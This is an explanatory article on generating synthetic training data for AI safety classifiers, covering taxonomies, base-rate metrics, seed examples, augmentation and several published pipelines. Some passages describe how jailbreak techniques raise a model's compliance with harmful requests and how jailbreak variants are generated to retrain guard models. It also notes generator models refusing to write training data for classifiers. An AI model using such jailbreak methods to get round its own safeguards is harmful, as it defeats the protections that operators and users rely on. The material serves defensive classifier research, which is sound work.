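# Synthetic training data for safety classifiers: expanding seed examples by query augmentation, paraphrasing and repeated curation

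## What is a safety classifier, and why is its training data generated?

A safety classifier, also called a "guard model" or "guardrail", is a model that labels text as safe or unsafe. Companies that run chatbots use one alongside the main language model to screen what users type, what the chatbot writes back, or both. The operator can then block flagged text, pass it to a slower and more careful check, or only log it. The chatbot itself has usually been trained to refuse harmful requests, and the classifier is a second layer of protection for cases that training misses.

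What counts as unsafe depends on a taxonomy, a written list of harm categories with definitions. The taxonomy for *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's family of safety classifiers, has six categories: sexually explicit material, hate speech, dangerous content, harassment, violence, and obscenity. It makes exceptions for sex education and medical vocabulary. Other developers define harm differently, and no taxonomy suits every setting. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) acknowledge this limitation of OpenAI's taxonomy in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. The taxonomy classifies "I will kill you" as violence, though the same words might be unobjectionable in a novel.

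In the traditional approach described in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), people curate thousands of safe and unsafe examples under a predefined policy, then train a classifier on them. The policy text is not part of the model's input. The model learns only from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones, so any gap or oddity in the examples tends to carry over into the classifier.

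Developers now usually build a safety classifier from a pretrained language model. For each training example, the model outputs a probability that the text is unsafe, and training adjusts its weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which for a single example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. If the model is confidently right but the label is wrong, the large loss therefore pulls the weights in the wrong direction. ShieldGemma computes the probability that a text is unsafe from the model's prediction of the next word. The model is given the text, a short statement of the rule and the question of whether the text violates it, and the probability of "Yes" is divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No". The operator then picks a threshold above which a text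 is flagged.

Judging a prompt and judging a response are different tasks. ShieldGemma's rule for prompts covers text that contains harmful content or tries to elicit it, including requests that look innocent. Its rule for responses covers only what the chatbot wrote, with the prompt as context. If a chatbot politely refuses a harmful prompt, the prompt is therefore unsafe but the response is safe. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) adds a third task, detecting refusals, because they can't be identified from harm labels alone. If a user asks how to kill a Python process (stop a stuck computer program), a helpful answer and a needless refusal are both harmless, but the refusal doesn't help the user.

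Anthropic began with one classifier for prompts and another for responses. The response classifier, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), produces a new score at every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. But some replies look harmless unless you know the question, so the later system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) has an "exchange classifier" that reads the reply together with the prompt.

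### Precision, recall and the base rate

Harmful queries are rare, which makes a classifier's results easy to misread. Suppose that 0.1% of 1,000,000 queries are harmful, and that the classifier catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,890 | 989,110 | 1,000,000 |

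Recall is the share of harmful queries that the classifier catches, here 900 out of 1,000, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless queries that it wrongly flags, here 9,990 out of 999,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 900 out of 10,890, or about 8%, so roughly eleven of every twelve flagged queries were harmless. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

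Whether 0.1% is a realistic figure depends on the category, and it is too high for the rarest kinds of harm. OpenAI estimated in the same post that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% possible signs of psychosis or mania. In the older traffic that Markov and colleagues sampled, 0.04% of prompts included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. Most of their other categories were more common than 0.1%. In a random sample of production traffic, 0.17% of texts were hateful, 0.48% violent and 1.49% sexual, and 3.4% got at least one undesired label. At a base rate of 3.4%, the same classifier in the table would have a precision of about 76%.

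If 0.1% of inputs are harmful, reaching even 50% precision without losing recall would require a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. Developers of live products do work with rates this low. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for its predecessor.

Precision on its own is easy to inflate. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, comes with the warning that a model can score high on precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content. The usual remedy is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

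$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two, so the classifier in the table gets an F1 of only 0.15. On a test set in which half the queries are harmful, the same classifier's precision rises to 99% and its F1 to 0.94. An F1 score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many false alarms a live product will raise, and F1 scores from test sets with different proportions of harmful queries are hard to compare.

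F1 also depends on the threshold, but AUPRC does not. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. A classifier that ranks every harmful query above every harmless one scores 1, while random scores give roughly the base rate, which in the example would be 0.001. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple (2025) chose AUPRC alongside F1 in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* because it is informative when unsafe examples are rare. However, an operator has to run the classifier at a single threshold, and a high AUPRC does not guarantee good performance there.

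### Why collecting real examples is not enough

The same base rate makes it impractical to collect training data by drawing queries at random and having people label them. A team that wants 10,000 harmful examples at a base rate of 0.1% must label about 10 million queries. With three raters per query, as in ShieldGemma, that comes to 30 million judgements. To find 10,000 hateful threats, which have a base rate of 0.017%, the team would have to label almost 59 million queries.

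Active learning makes the search more efficient. Markov and colleagues used the current classifier's scores to help choose which texts people labelled next. They selected mostly texts whose scores indicated a likely violation or were uncertain, plus some random ones. For hateful threats, this raised the share of real cases among the selected texts from 0.03% to 0.67%, a 22-fold increase, but collecting 10,000 examples of such threats would still mean labelling about 1.5 million texts. The method also requires a working first classifier and real traffic, which a product does not have before launch.

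Scarcity is the main reason for generating data. Adversarial queries, in which a user disguises a harmful request, are even scarcer than plain harmful ones, and *ShieldGemma* gives this as a reason for its largely synthetic training set. Privacy is another reason, because a company may not want its staff to read real conversations or its training set to contain them. Ilin and colleagues name privacy among the problems their pipeline is meant to solve, and Sharma and colleagues took even their harmless examples from outside contractors instead of production traffic. *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) points out that having people write attacks exposes them to toxic material and tires them, and that the burden falls heavily on people from marginalised groups, whose experience the work most needs.

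When a company prohibits something it previously allowed, it has no labelled examples under the new rule, and its old labels may now be wrong. If it generates its training data, it can rewrite the rule and produce a new training set from it. Sharma and colleagues present this as a central advantage of their approach.

Labelled examples are still needed to train safety classifiers, at least those that must read all content, even though a capable language model can read a policy and apply it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models do this, so a developer can change the policy without retraining them. But OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still perform better, and that reasoning through a policy takes too much time and computing power to run on all content. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses a small, fast classifier to pick out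 the relevant content, which a reasoning model then reviews.

A language model asked for a harmful query may produce a harmless one, so labelling generated queries by what was requested introduces errors. Markov and colleagues added synthetic examples labelled this way, twice as many as they had in their existing labelled set, and their classifier got worse. They suspected that noise in the new examples was the cause. Most of the work in later pipelines goes into preventing synthetic data from making the classifier worse.

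### From early templates to a full pipeline

Markov and colleagues used synthetic data because they could find few public examples of self-harm and graphic violence. They wrote templates with slots for details such as the narrator, the time of the event, the type of text and a word that had to appear. They filled the slots at random and gave the results to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time. The labelled output was the training data for a first classifier. For categories that stayed rare after several rounds of active learning, they put real undesired examples in the prompt and asked for more like them.

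Google's AART (AI-Assisted Red-Teaming) made the procedure more systematic a year later. A language model first lists harmful concepts, text formats and geographic regions. Developers prune the lists and decide how many queries they want from each. The model then writes a query for a combination such as illegal logging, a textbook chapter and Papua New Guinea. The combination is recorded, so each query has a description of what it was supposed to contain. Radharapu and colleagues built AART to test new applications before launch, and ShieldGemma's developers later used it to produce training data.

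A full pipeline today runs roughly as follows, though few systems include every step and the order varies. Experts write the taxonomy, and people write or choose seed examples, which are queries with trusted labels that show what each category looks like. A language model, the generator, expands the seeds in two ways. Query augmentation changes the topic, setting, form or style, so the new query may be about something else entirely. Paraphrasing rewords a query and is supposed to keep the meaning. Each new query gets an intended label from its seed or the generator's instruction. Filters then remove duplicates, refusals and off-target queries, and human raters or judge models (language models that check the text) confirm or correct the labels. The developers train the classifier on the remaining queries and use its failures to guide the next round of curation.

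Three such systems come up again and again in what follows.

In Apple's pipeline, Ilin and colleagues expanded public datasets and human-written attacks into 1 million queries, half safe and half unsafe. They used these queries to train a classifier of about 300 million parameters. The classifier labels only prompts, not model responses, as either safe or unsafe.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are mainly meant to keep a chatbot from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training data starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about permitted and restricted content. A language model without the usual refusal training writes queries and replies for each rule, and further steps translate them, paraphrase them and combine them with known attack techniques.

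ShieldGemma comes in three sizes, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, and classifies both prompts and responses. Google's team generated 120,000 examples, added 14,000 from an existing dataset, and selected 15,000 for human raters to label by majority vote.

Developers compare their classifiers on a handful of public test sets, which differ a good deal in what they contain:

- ToxicChat holds 10,166 real user queries to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, found 7.10% of them toxic and 1.75% to be jailbreaks, attempts to trick the chatbot into ignoring its rules.
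- WildGuardMix, from Rao and colleagues, has 92,000 labelled items, mostly synthetic, with both direct and adversarial prompts. Its test portion consists of 1,725 prompt-response pairs with labels from three human annotators each.
- The OpenAI Moderation set, which Markov and colleagues released, has 1,680 texts labelled for eight categories. Much of it is web text, which resembles neither a user's prompt nor a chatbot's reply.
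- HarmBench is a list of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them text-only and 110 involving images, which Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, sorted into seven categories. It has no safe examples, so a classifier that flagged every query would get a perfect score on it.

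## What makes a good set of seed examples?

Seed examples shape every query generated from them. At Apple, domain experts first listed the harm categories. Red-teamers, who try to make a system fail, then wrote example queries for each category, especially borderline ones. Ilin and colleagues don't say how many categories there were, but they print one of their prompts, which asks a language model for a single music request that contains self-harm and gives it two seeds to imitate. In one, the user announces an act of self-harm. The other, "Give me songs for when everything feels pointless and empty", contains no word that a simple filter would catch.

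With only the explicit seed, the generator would probably have written more announcements like it, and a classifier could have learned to spot them from a few words. The subtler seed widens the category to include despair that a user only hints at. Both seeds also give the generator examples of the short song requests that people send this product.

Fraud is a milder example. An unsafe seed might be "Write a text message that tricks someone into giving me their bank code", and its harmless partner "Write a text message warning my grandmother about texts that ask for her bank code". Both ask for a text message and mention a bank code, so the classifier can't use those words to separate them and has to detect what the user wants to do.

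The seeds largely determine which harms the classifier learns about. Apple's final classifier reached an F1 of only 0.615 on the OpenAI Moderation set, compared with 0.814 for the best earlier model that Ilin and colleagues list. They suspect the score is low because the set includes kinds of harm that their training data barely covered. This is plausible but untested, and the unfamiliar style may also have hurt the classifier, since much of the set is web text.

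Seeds also record where the boundary between safe and unsafe requests lies. Suppose a company wants a fake text message from a bank for its staff's anti-fraud training. The word "fraud" in a taxonomy doesn't settle whether that request is safe. Somebody has to decide, and the seed's label carries that decision into the generated examples. If a red-teamer mislabels the request and the generator writes 1,000 close variants, the training set gains up to 1,000 wrong labels.

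Good seed examples match the way real users write. A red-teamer may compose a tidy sentence where a real user would type "need a txt that gets her to send the bank code". Apple's team also took source queries from public datasets, including the real user queries in ToxicChat. These queries have real users' phrasing, but other people labeled them using a different taxonomy.

### Starting from written rules

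Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers start from rules instead of example queries. Sharma and colleagues' constitution for chemical weapons lists what the classifier should block, such as acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, and a companion list covers permitted topics, such as school chemistry. For the bank-code example, the developers would write a rule against "composing messages that trick people into revealing security codes", and the generator would produce the queries.

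Gaps are easier to find in a list of rules than in several hundred example queries. A reviewer reading the rules can notice, for example, that they cover text messages but not phone calls. Sharma and colleagues recommend revising the constitution regularly as evaluations expose weaknesses.

They also tested whether the method works for new rules. Their first system covered a wider range of weapons, and they trained a second one on the chemical-weapons constitution. In automated tests, the second system cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, and it raised refusals on production traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. They had improved the method between the two, so the systems aren't directly comparable. But when they applied the improved method to the first system's constitution, the false-positive rate on production traffic was about 1.74%. The topics the rules cover therefore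 seem to affect the false-positive rate even when the method stays the same.

A short rule still leaves a lot to the generator. The company Astroware, which built the open classifier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) on the same idea, warns that a broad instruction produces only a few typical kinds of query. The classifier's constitution therefore has 46 files and 2,940 subcategories. Each file on a harmful topic describes the prohibited behaviour and the legitimate uses closest to it. Astroware argues that a category name can be used to sort collected queries, but does not define where fraud ends and fraud prevention begins. The drawbacks are that somebody has to write and maintain all this detail, and that some subcategories can end up with too few examples.

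The bigger weakness of rules is that they don't show how users write. Astroware found that generated prompts were grammatically uniform, overly explicit and unlike real traffic. A classifier can learn these quirks instead of the policy. The company therefore reintroduced existing prompts, some from real users and some from public benchmarks, but only as examples of style. The generator copies their length, tone and vocabulary, while the constitution determines the label. An ordinary seed example has to supply both the style and the label.

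*HaloGuard 1.0* reports an average F1 of 0.909 for its smaller model on seven public test sets. However, some of the examples whose style it imitated came from the training portions of the same datasets, so the score is weak evidence that imitating them would suit a different product's traffic.

*BARRED* (2026) divides the work similarly for companies with their own policies. The developer supplies a task description and a few unlabelled examples, and the pipeline generates labelled ones. On four tasks, 3-billion-parameter models trained on this data matched or beat both much larger guard models and frontier language models. *Fence* (2026) instead proposes using a second model to distinguish generated examples from real ones, which exposes the differences between them but requires some real examples.

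Anthropic has not fully solved the problem either. Cunningham and colleagues' description of the later system still lists training data closer to production traffic as a possible improvement.

### Starting from a taxonomy alone

A bare taxonomy takes the least work to prepare, since it can be little more than a list of topics. *SAGE-RT* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) expanded one into 51,000 prompts without a large set of hand-written seeds, though its instructions to the models included a few examples. A language model first divided an existing taxonomy of 6 categories and 32 subcategories into about 320 narrower topics. An uncensored model then wrote blog posts, articles, book summaries and social media posts on each topic. From each text, another model extracted nine types of query, including direct questions, role-play and coding tasks, and rewrote them over several passes to make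 them more varied.

The intermediate step of using longer texts is meant to improve coverage. An article about bank fraud will mention steps that the taxonomy doesn't, such as finding phone numbers or imitating a bank's tone, and the model can turn each into a query. Kumar and colleagues criticised the earlier AART method for producing repetitive queries, many of which opened with the same phrase.

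Kumar and colleagues tested their prompts as attacks on ten chatbots. For every chatbot, at least one prompt in each of the six broad categories got an unsafe answer. That is a low bar, and it doesn't show that the prompts would make good training data for a classifier, which needs correct labels. They built the dataset for red-teaming and for training chatbots, and did not train a classifier on it. One of the paper's examples of a "dangerous" type of question asks how women in countries with strict Sharia laws can discreetly get birth control and abortions. Under many taxonomies, that would be a harmless request for medical help.

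*Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) offers a general explanation for such cases. A model that is simply asked for "unsafe" examples relies on what its own training treats as unsafe, which may not match the developer's policy. It also produces some harmless examples, and training on these makes a model refuse too much.

More precise definitions seem to help. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a classifier for security threats to AI agents, a team at Ant Group defined 185 narrow risks, 160 in user queries and 25 in agents' responses. It then had 74 open models write examples for each. In a second round, the team chose at most one accepted harmful example per model and risk, and used these generated examples as seeds for more.

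The team trained separate classifiers on each round's data and on the two rounds combined. With the largest model, F1 on the team's own test of user queries was 0.967 for the definitions-only data, 0.966 for the generated-seed data and 0.970 for the combined data. On queries adapted from public datasets, the scores were 0.902, 0.914 and 0.913. The combined set was nearly twice as large as either part, so some of the small gain on the team's own test may come from size alone. For threats that a developer can define this narrowly, generated seeds add little to good definitions. The experiment had no hand-written seeds, so it can't show what those would have added, especially for harms such as harassment, which are harder to define.

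### How few seeds are enough?

One seed per method of attack can be enough if the classifier only has to learn a new way of disguising harms it already recognises. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) examines how a company that discovers a successful jailbreak could quickly block similar ones. The researchers used six known jailbreak strategies and, in the hardest setting, gave the defence a single successful attack from each. A language model summarised how the observed attack worked, then wrote new attacks in the same style for other harmful requests. The researchers ran this 1,000 times per strategy, mixed the results with ordinary user queries, and fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, on the mixture.

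The success rate of new attacks using the same strategies fell more than 240-fold. For attacks using altered versions of those strategies, such as a different encoding of the harmful request, it fell more than 15-fold. To measure how much the generated variants helped, the researchers also trained a guard on only the observed attacks, repeated to fill a dataset of the same size. Averaged over both tests, about 12% of attacks succeeded against this guard, compared with about 1.3% against the guard trained on the full set of variants. Switching from the weakest generator to the strongest helped less, reducing successful attacks by about 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady.

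These numbers make a single seed look more powerful than it is. The guard model could already recognize much harmful content, and the harmful requests in the new attacks came from a separate list. The altered attacks were still variants of the six known strategies. In the bank-code example, one request hidden inside a role-play might teach the classifier to detect harmful requests in that kind of role-play, but not what counts as fraud.

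After fine-tuning, the guard refused only slightly more harmless queries. Peng and colleagues point out that this may be partly because they trained and tested it on ordinary queries from the same dataset. They also note that somebody has to notice the first attack and update the system in time, so the approach offers little protection if a single harmful answer can do serious damage. They add that attackers who know how the defence works may be able to design attacks that evade it.

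Constitutional Classifiers later used a related idea, giving a model descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and having it write new attacks for the training set. Sharma and colleagues warn that low-quality attacks can make the classifier worse, and recommend checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without refusal training.

Teaching a classifier a whole category takes more seeds. *ToxiCraft* (Hui, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tested this on four datasets of social media posts, mostly tweets, labelled for hate speech, offensive language or sexism. The researchers drew between 50 and 200 seeds at random and asked GPT-4 to identify what made them harmful, such as the theme or the group under attack. GPT-4 then wrote new posts that kept those features but randomly varied details such as tone, swearing, irony, country and year. The researchers moved the best tenth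 of these posts to other themes and added them to the pool of seeds. The target was 1,000 generated posts per dataset.

The table gives the results for BERT, a small language model that Hui and colleagues trained as the classifier. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes, given here as a percentage.

| Dataset | All human-labelled data | 50 seeds | 100 seeds | 150 seeds | 200 seeds |
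|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHSD (hate and offensive speech) | 86 | 62.4 | 74.7 | 85.5 | 89.0 |
| HTPO (hate in US election tweets) | 74 | 40.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 | 70.3 |
| HASOC (hate and offensive speech) | 58.2 | 15.2 | 27.3 | 44.1 | 58.9 |
| CMS (sexism) | 85 | 53.2 | 75.6 | 86.0 | 86.3 |

Fifty seeds fell far short on every dataset. With 200, the classifier roughly matched or slightly beat one trained on the full human-labelled data (between 2,000 and 3,800 posts), except on the election tweets, where it stayed a few points behind. How many seeds are enough depends heavily on how the generator expands them. When the researchers gave GPT-4 200 seeds and simply asked for more examples, the macro-F1 was only 63.2 on AHSD and 32.6 on HASOC.

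The table warrants caution for three reasons. Hui and colleagues can't rule out a data leak behind the AHSD result, so GPT-4 may have already seen those tweets. The lowest HASOC scores are also odd. A classifier that labelled every post in that dataset harmless would get a macro-F1 of about 44, so a score of 15.2 suggests a serious problem with the balance between the classes, not just a shortage of examples. Finally, short social media posts are very different from the requests that people send to a chatbot.

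Hui and colleagues also note that their method depends on high-quality seeds, which are hard to get in specialised or sensitive areas. They chose their seeds at random. They suggest, but have not yet tested, choosing seeds whose embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) are as different from each other as possible. For the bank-code category, this would mean replacing some variations on the text message with a phone call, an email and a fake website.

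## How does query augmentation turn seeds into new queries?

Apple's pipeline expands its seeds in three steps, which Ilin and colleagues call tiers. A language model first lists variations on each concept in the taxonomy. Templates then turn these concepts into requests that a real user might make, and the last tier changes the style and tone of those requests.

The first tier, concept expansion, introduces new kinds of harm. In the fraud category, it might start from "stealing bank codes" and add "fake delivery fees", "romance scams" and "calls from a false tax office". A classifier trained only on queries about bank codes may miss a romance scam, however varied their wording. The new concepts must also stay within the taxonomy. If the model expands "romance scams" to include ordinary breakups, the later tiers will produce harmless queries with the intended label "unsafe".

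The second tier puts each concept into a realistic request, such as one for a text message or a phone script. Ilin and colleagues print a template with a blank for the concept. The template is an instruction to a language model to write one short music request about that concept in a prescribed tone. Because the model composes the query, the same template and concept can give a different query each time.

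Style mutation, the third tier, might turn "write a text that gets her to send the bank code" into a stiff business letter or a hurried message full of abbreviations. The harmful intent should stay the same. Without this tier, most queries would have the generator's usual tone.

### Why 40,000 slots don't give 40,000 different queries

Suppose a taxonomy has 10 categories. The model finds 20 concepts for each, and the developers write 25 templates and 8 styles:

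$$10 \times 20 \times 25 \times 8 = 40{,}000$$

The generator writes queries for each of these combinations. But they cover only 200 concepts, each of which appears 200 times. Doubling the number of styles would give 80,000 combinations without adding any new kinds of harm.

Some slots make no sense, such as a romance scam in the form of a maths exercise. Others overlap, as a text message asking for a bank code may differ by only two or three words from one asking for a one-time password.

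Repetition gets worse when developers want several queries per slot. Suppose they want 800,000 queries, or 20 per slot, and the generator has 10 equally likely ideas for each slot. The expected number of different ideas in 20 attempts is

$$10 \times (1 - 0.9^{20}) \approx 8.8$$

The 800,000 queries would then contain only about 351,000 different ideas, even if no two slots overlapped. Real generators produce some ideas more often than others, which lowers the number further.

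Apple's million queries break down as follows:

| | Safe | Unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 400,000 | 400,000 | 800,000 |
| Paraphrased | 100,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The two rows overlap. One prompt that Ilin and colleagues present as augmentation has the model replace words with synonyms and keep the meaning, which is closer to paraphrasing. Some of the 800,000 may therefore be rewordings with no new content. The team compared classifiers trained on different numbers of augmented queries but did not test the tiers separately, so the results can't show whether the new concepts helped more than the new styles.

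### Measuring variety

Developers need some way to tell a varied set of queries from a repetitive one. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) compares the common measures, most of which count repeated words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. To get the n-gram diversity score, you join all the texts together, divide the number of different n-grams by the total number of n-grams, and add up the results for n from 1 to 4:

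$$\text{n-gram diversity} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} \frac{\text{number of different n-grams}}{\text{total number of n-grams}}$$

The maximum is 4, which means that nothing repeats. Here are three tiny sets of two queries each:

| Queries | Different words | N-gram diversity | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "get her bank code", "get his bank code" | 5 of 8 | 3.48 | Almost the same |
| "get her bank code", "obtain grandma's account PIN" | 8 of 8 | 4 | Almost the same |
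| "get her bank code", "fake a delivery fee" | 8 of 8 | 4 | Different |

The score detects the repetition in the first row but doesn't distinguish the second row from the third. Embedding spread, the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of queries, should distinguish them. The distance used is often cosine distance, which is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. The average should be small in the second row and larger in the third, provided that the embedding model places queries with similar meanings close together. But embedding models can perform poorly. On news summaries in the 2024 comparison, a similarity score based on embeddings barely distinguished human writing from model writing, while several word-based measures did distinguish them.

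The compression ratio is quicker to compute. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by storing repeated passages more briefly, so repetitive text shrinks more. If 1,000 queries take up 60 kilobytes and compress to 20, the ratio is 3. If another set of the same size compresses only to 30, its ratio is 2 and it is more varied. Some researchers use the opposite convention. In *SPA* (2026), a study of how to teach language models new facts, a low value indicates repetition.

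Longer texts repeat more words, so comparing sets with different text lengths is misleading. *SPA* handles this by cutting every text to exactly 100 words. None of these measures checks the quality of the text, so a set of random characters would score as highly diverse. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) combined diversity with coherence and success at showing the target behaviour. The combined score tracked classifier performance more consistently than coherence and success alone.

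### ShieldGemma's grid and critic

Google's 2024 pipeline for *ShieldGemma* applied AART's method to a grid with five attributes: harm type, topic, subtopic, use case and locale. Google's language model Gemini generated the topics and subtopics for four types of harm, along with use cases such as emails, tweets and FAQs. The pipeline produced 50,000 prompts and 50,000 prompt-response pairs, spread evenly over the harm types, topics and use cases.

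The grid pushes the generator beyond the most typical examples of each harm, but it controls only what the developers request. In the team's own example, the request combined hate speech, chefs, stereotypes, a report and the UK, and the model wrote a query in which a restaurant worker asks for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Nothing in the query relates to the UK. It probably isn't hate speech either, since ShieldGemma's definition concerns protected attributes such as race, religion and disability, and doesn't list occupation. The human raters had to catch such misses.

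In a second step, the team looked for gaps that the grid had left. They repeatedly drew a batch of examples and prompted a critic model to suggest how to make them more varied in meaning and sentence structure. A generator then wrote a new example that followed the suggestion. This produced 5,000 prompts and 5,000 prompt-response pairs. The team then made another 5,000 of each, intended to be harder to classify, for 20,000 examples in all.

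The critic reads many examples together, so it can notice patterns that no attribute covers. If every fraud query in a batch is a blunt command, the critic might suggest hiding the request in a long story about a family quarrel. But because it sees only one batch at a time, it may suggest something that the other 100,000 examples already contain. It also can't suggest kinds of fraud outside its knowledge.

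### GRAID: new examples near old ones

*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025) guides the generator with positions in embedding space instead of a grid that describes examples in words. The team at Capital One, an American bank, wanted to expand small datasets without changing the overall distribution of examples.

The first stage represents each existing example by a target vector, the sum of the embeddings of its tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, to reconstruct the example from this vector and the name of its harm category. The sum doesn't preserve word order, so the model can't simply copy the original. Instead, it writes a similar example, which is useful because it differs from the original.

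The training loss has two parts:

$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + 3\sum_i w_i d_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{-d_i}}{\sum_j e^{-d_j}}$$

The first part of the loss rewards the model for reproducing the text. In the second part, $d_i$ is the distance between the target vector and the i-th token of the output, and the weights $w_i$ are larger for closer tokens. If an output had two tokens at distances 1 and 3, their weights would be 0.88 and 0.12, and the weighted distance would be about 1.24. This part therefore mostly moves the nearest token towards the target and only loosely constrains the text as a whole. Rad and colleagues tried the average of all the tokens instead, but the model then wrote very short texts.

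Each target is the position of an existing example, so this stage adds queries close to the old data. It won't cover kinds of fraud that are far from every seed.

The second stage changes the examples more. One language model rewrites an example according to a list of permitted changes, and the result must pass three checks. An embedding model checks that the new text is different enough from the original. A second language model checks that the harm category is still the same and that the rewrite made at least one of the permitted changes. If a rewrite fails a check, the first model gets an explanation and instructions for another attempt. Most of the successful rewrites passed on the first cycle, but a considerable share of the failures passed on later cycles.

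Rad and colleagues tested the method on prompts from WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, another public safety dataset. They started with 600 examples per category, then added 600 from the first stage and 1,200 from the second. The classifiers were two small language models, ModernBERT and RoBERTa, which classified prompts by category of harm. The table gives their F1 scores, averaged over the categories.

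| Test set and classifier | Original data | After stage one | After both stages | Both stages, no checks in stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, ModernBERT | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| BeaverTails, RoBERTa | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| WildGuardMix, ModernBERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| WildGuardMix, RoBERTa | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The full pipeline raised F1 by 9 to 12 points, and the first stage accounted for more than half of the gain in every row of the table. That stage also doubled the amount of data, and the experiment did not compare it with 600 examples from an ordinary prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra data rather than the geometry.

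The evidence that the checks help is stronger, because the last two columns use training sets of equal size. Scores were 1 to 5 points higher with the checks. For ModernBERT on BeaverTails, adding 1,200 unchecked rewrites per category lowered F1 from 0.67 to 0.63.

### When the generator refuses

Every method so far depends on a generator that will write harmful queries. Models with safety training often refuse, even when the queries are for training a classifier. In early experiments, Rad and colleagues found Llama 3 less effective at writing malicious content, and they chose Mixtral, another open model, for the rewriting stage.

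*HarmAug* (Lee, Seong and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Gemma 1.1, a small Google model with 2 billion parameters, complied when asked for harmful instructions. It complied with plain requests 13% of the time. A jailbreak technique that makes a refusal less likely raised the rate to 97%, but a similar technique resulted in only 10%. The paper identified refusals by simply searching for typical refusal phrases, so a response counted as a success could still be a harmless or useless query.

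To build a classifier small enough for a phone, HarmAug trained a student model with 435 million parameters to imitate a teacher, the 8-billion-parameter guard model Llama Guard 3. The training data combined the training portion of WildGuardMix with 100,000 instructions from Gemma, which had been asked to write harmful ones. Other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each instruction. The teacher then labelled each instruction on its own, with the refusal, and with the harmful answer, so a harmless instruction from Gemma could still get the label "safe".

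The student learned from both the teacher's judgements and the dataset's labels. The table shows its AUPRC with and without the generated data. HarmBench here includes chatbots' responses, so it also has safe examples.

| Test set | Student, no generated data | Student with HarmAug | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.887 |
| ToxicChat | 0.684 | 0.755 | 0.482 |
| HarmBench | 0.881 | 0.884 | 0.900 |
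| WildGuardMix | 0.834 | 0.827 | 0.813 |
| Average | 0.796 | 0.836 | 0.772 |

The generated data helped most on OpenAI Moderation and ToxicChat, which differ from the student's original training data. It made no real difference on WildGuardMix, where the student already had training examples from the same source. You would expect this if augmentation mainly widens the range of queries a classifier can handle. Average F1 improved much less than ranking did, from 0.727 to 0.736, so decisions at the chosen threshold were only slightly better. The student cost about a quarter as much to run as the teacher.

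Lee and colleagues also grouped the instructions by their embeddings and found 332 clusters with the generated data, up from 65 without it. Some of that increase may come from the larger number of texts. The researchers suspect that the generated set still contains redundant instructions, and suggest showing the generator its earlier output to avoid repetition.

Developers can also fine-tune a generator on real harmful examples. *ToxiLab* (2024) first tested open models with prompting alone. Both Llama 2 models produced valid hate speech examples at most 10% of the time, Gemma always refused, and Mistral and Vicuna succeeded at least 85% of the time. Refusal also depended on the topic. The larger Llama 2 model almost never produced usable hate speech, but it produced valid political content at least 85% of the time.

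The researchers then fine-tuned Mistral on a mixture of hate speech, sexual content and violence. They added its output to the existing training data and trained a simple neural network to detect each kind of harm. The table shows the network's F1 scores. An epoch is one pass through the fine-tuning data.

| Source of the generated data | Hate | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
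| Mistral, prompts only | 0.608 | 0.534 | 0.700 | 0.560 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral, 1 epoch | 0.586 | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.593 |
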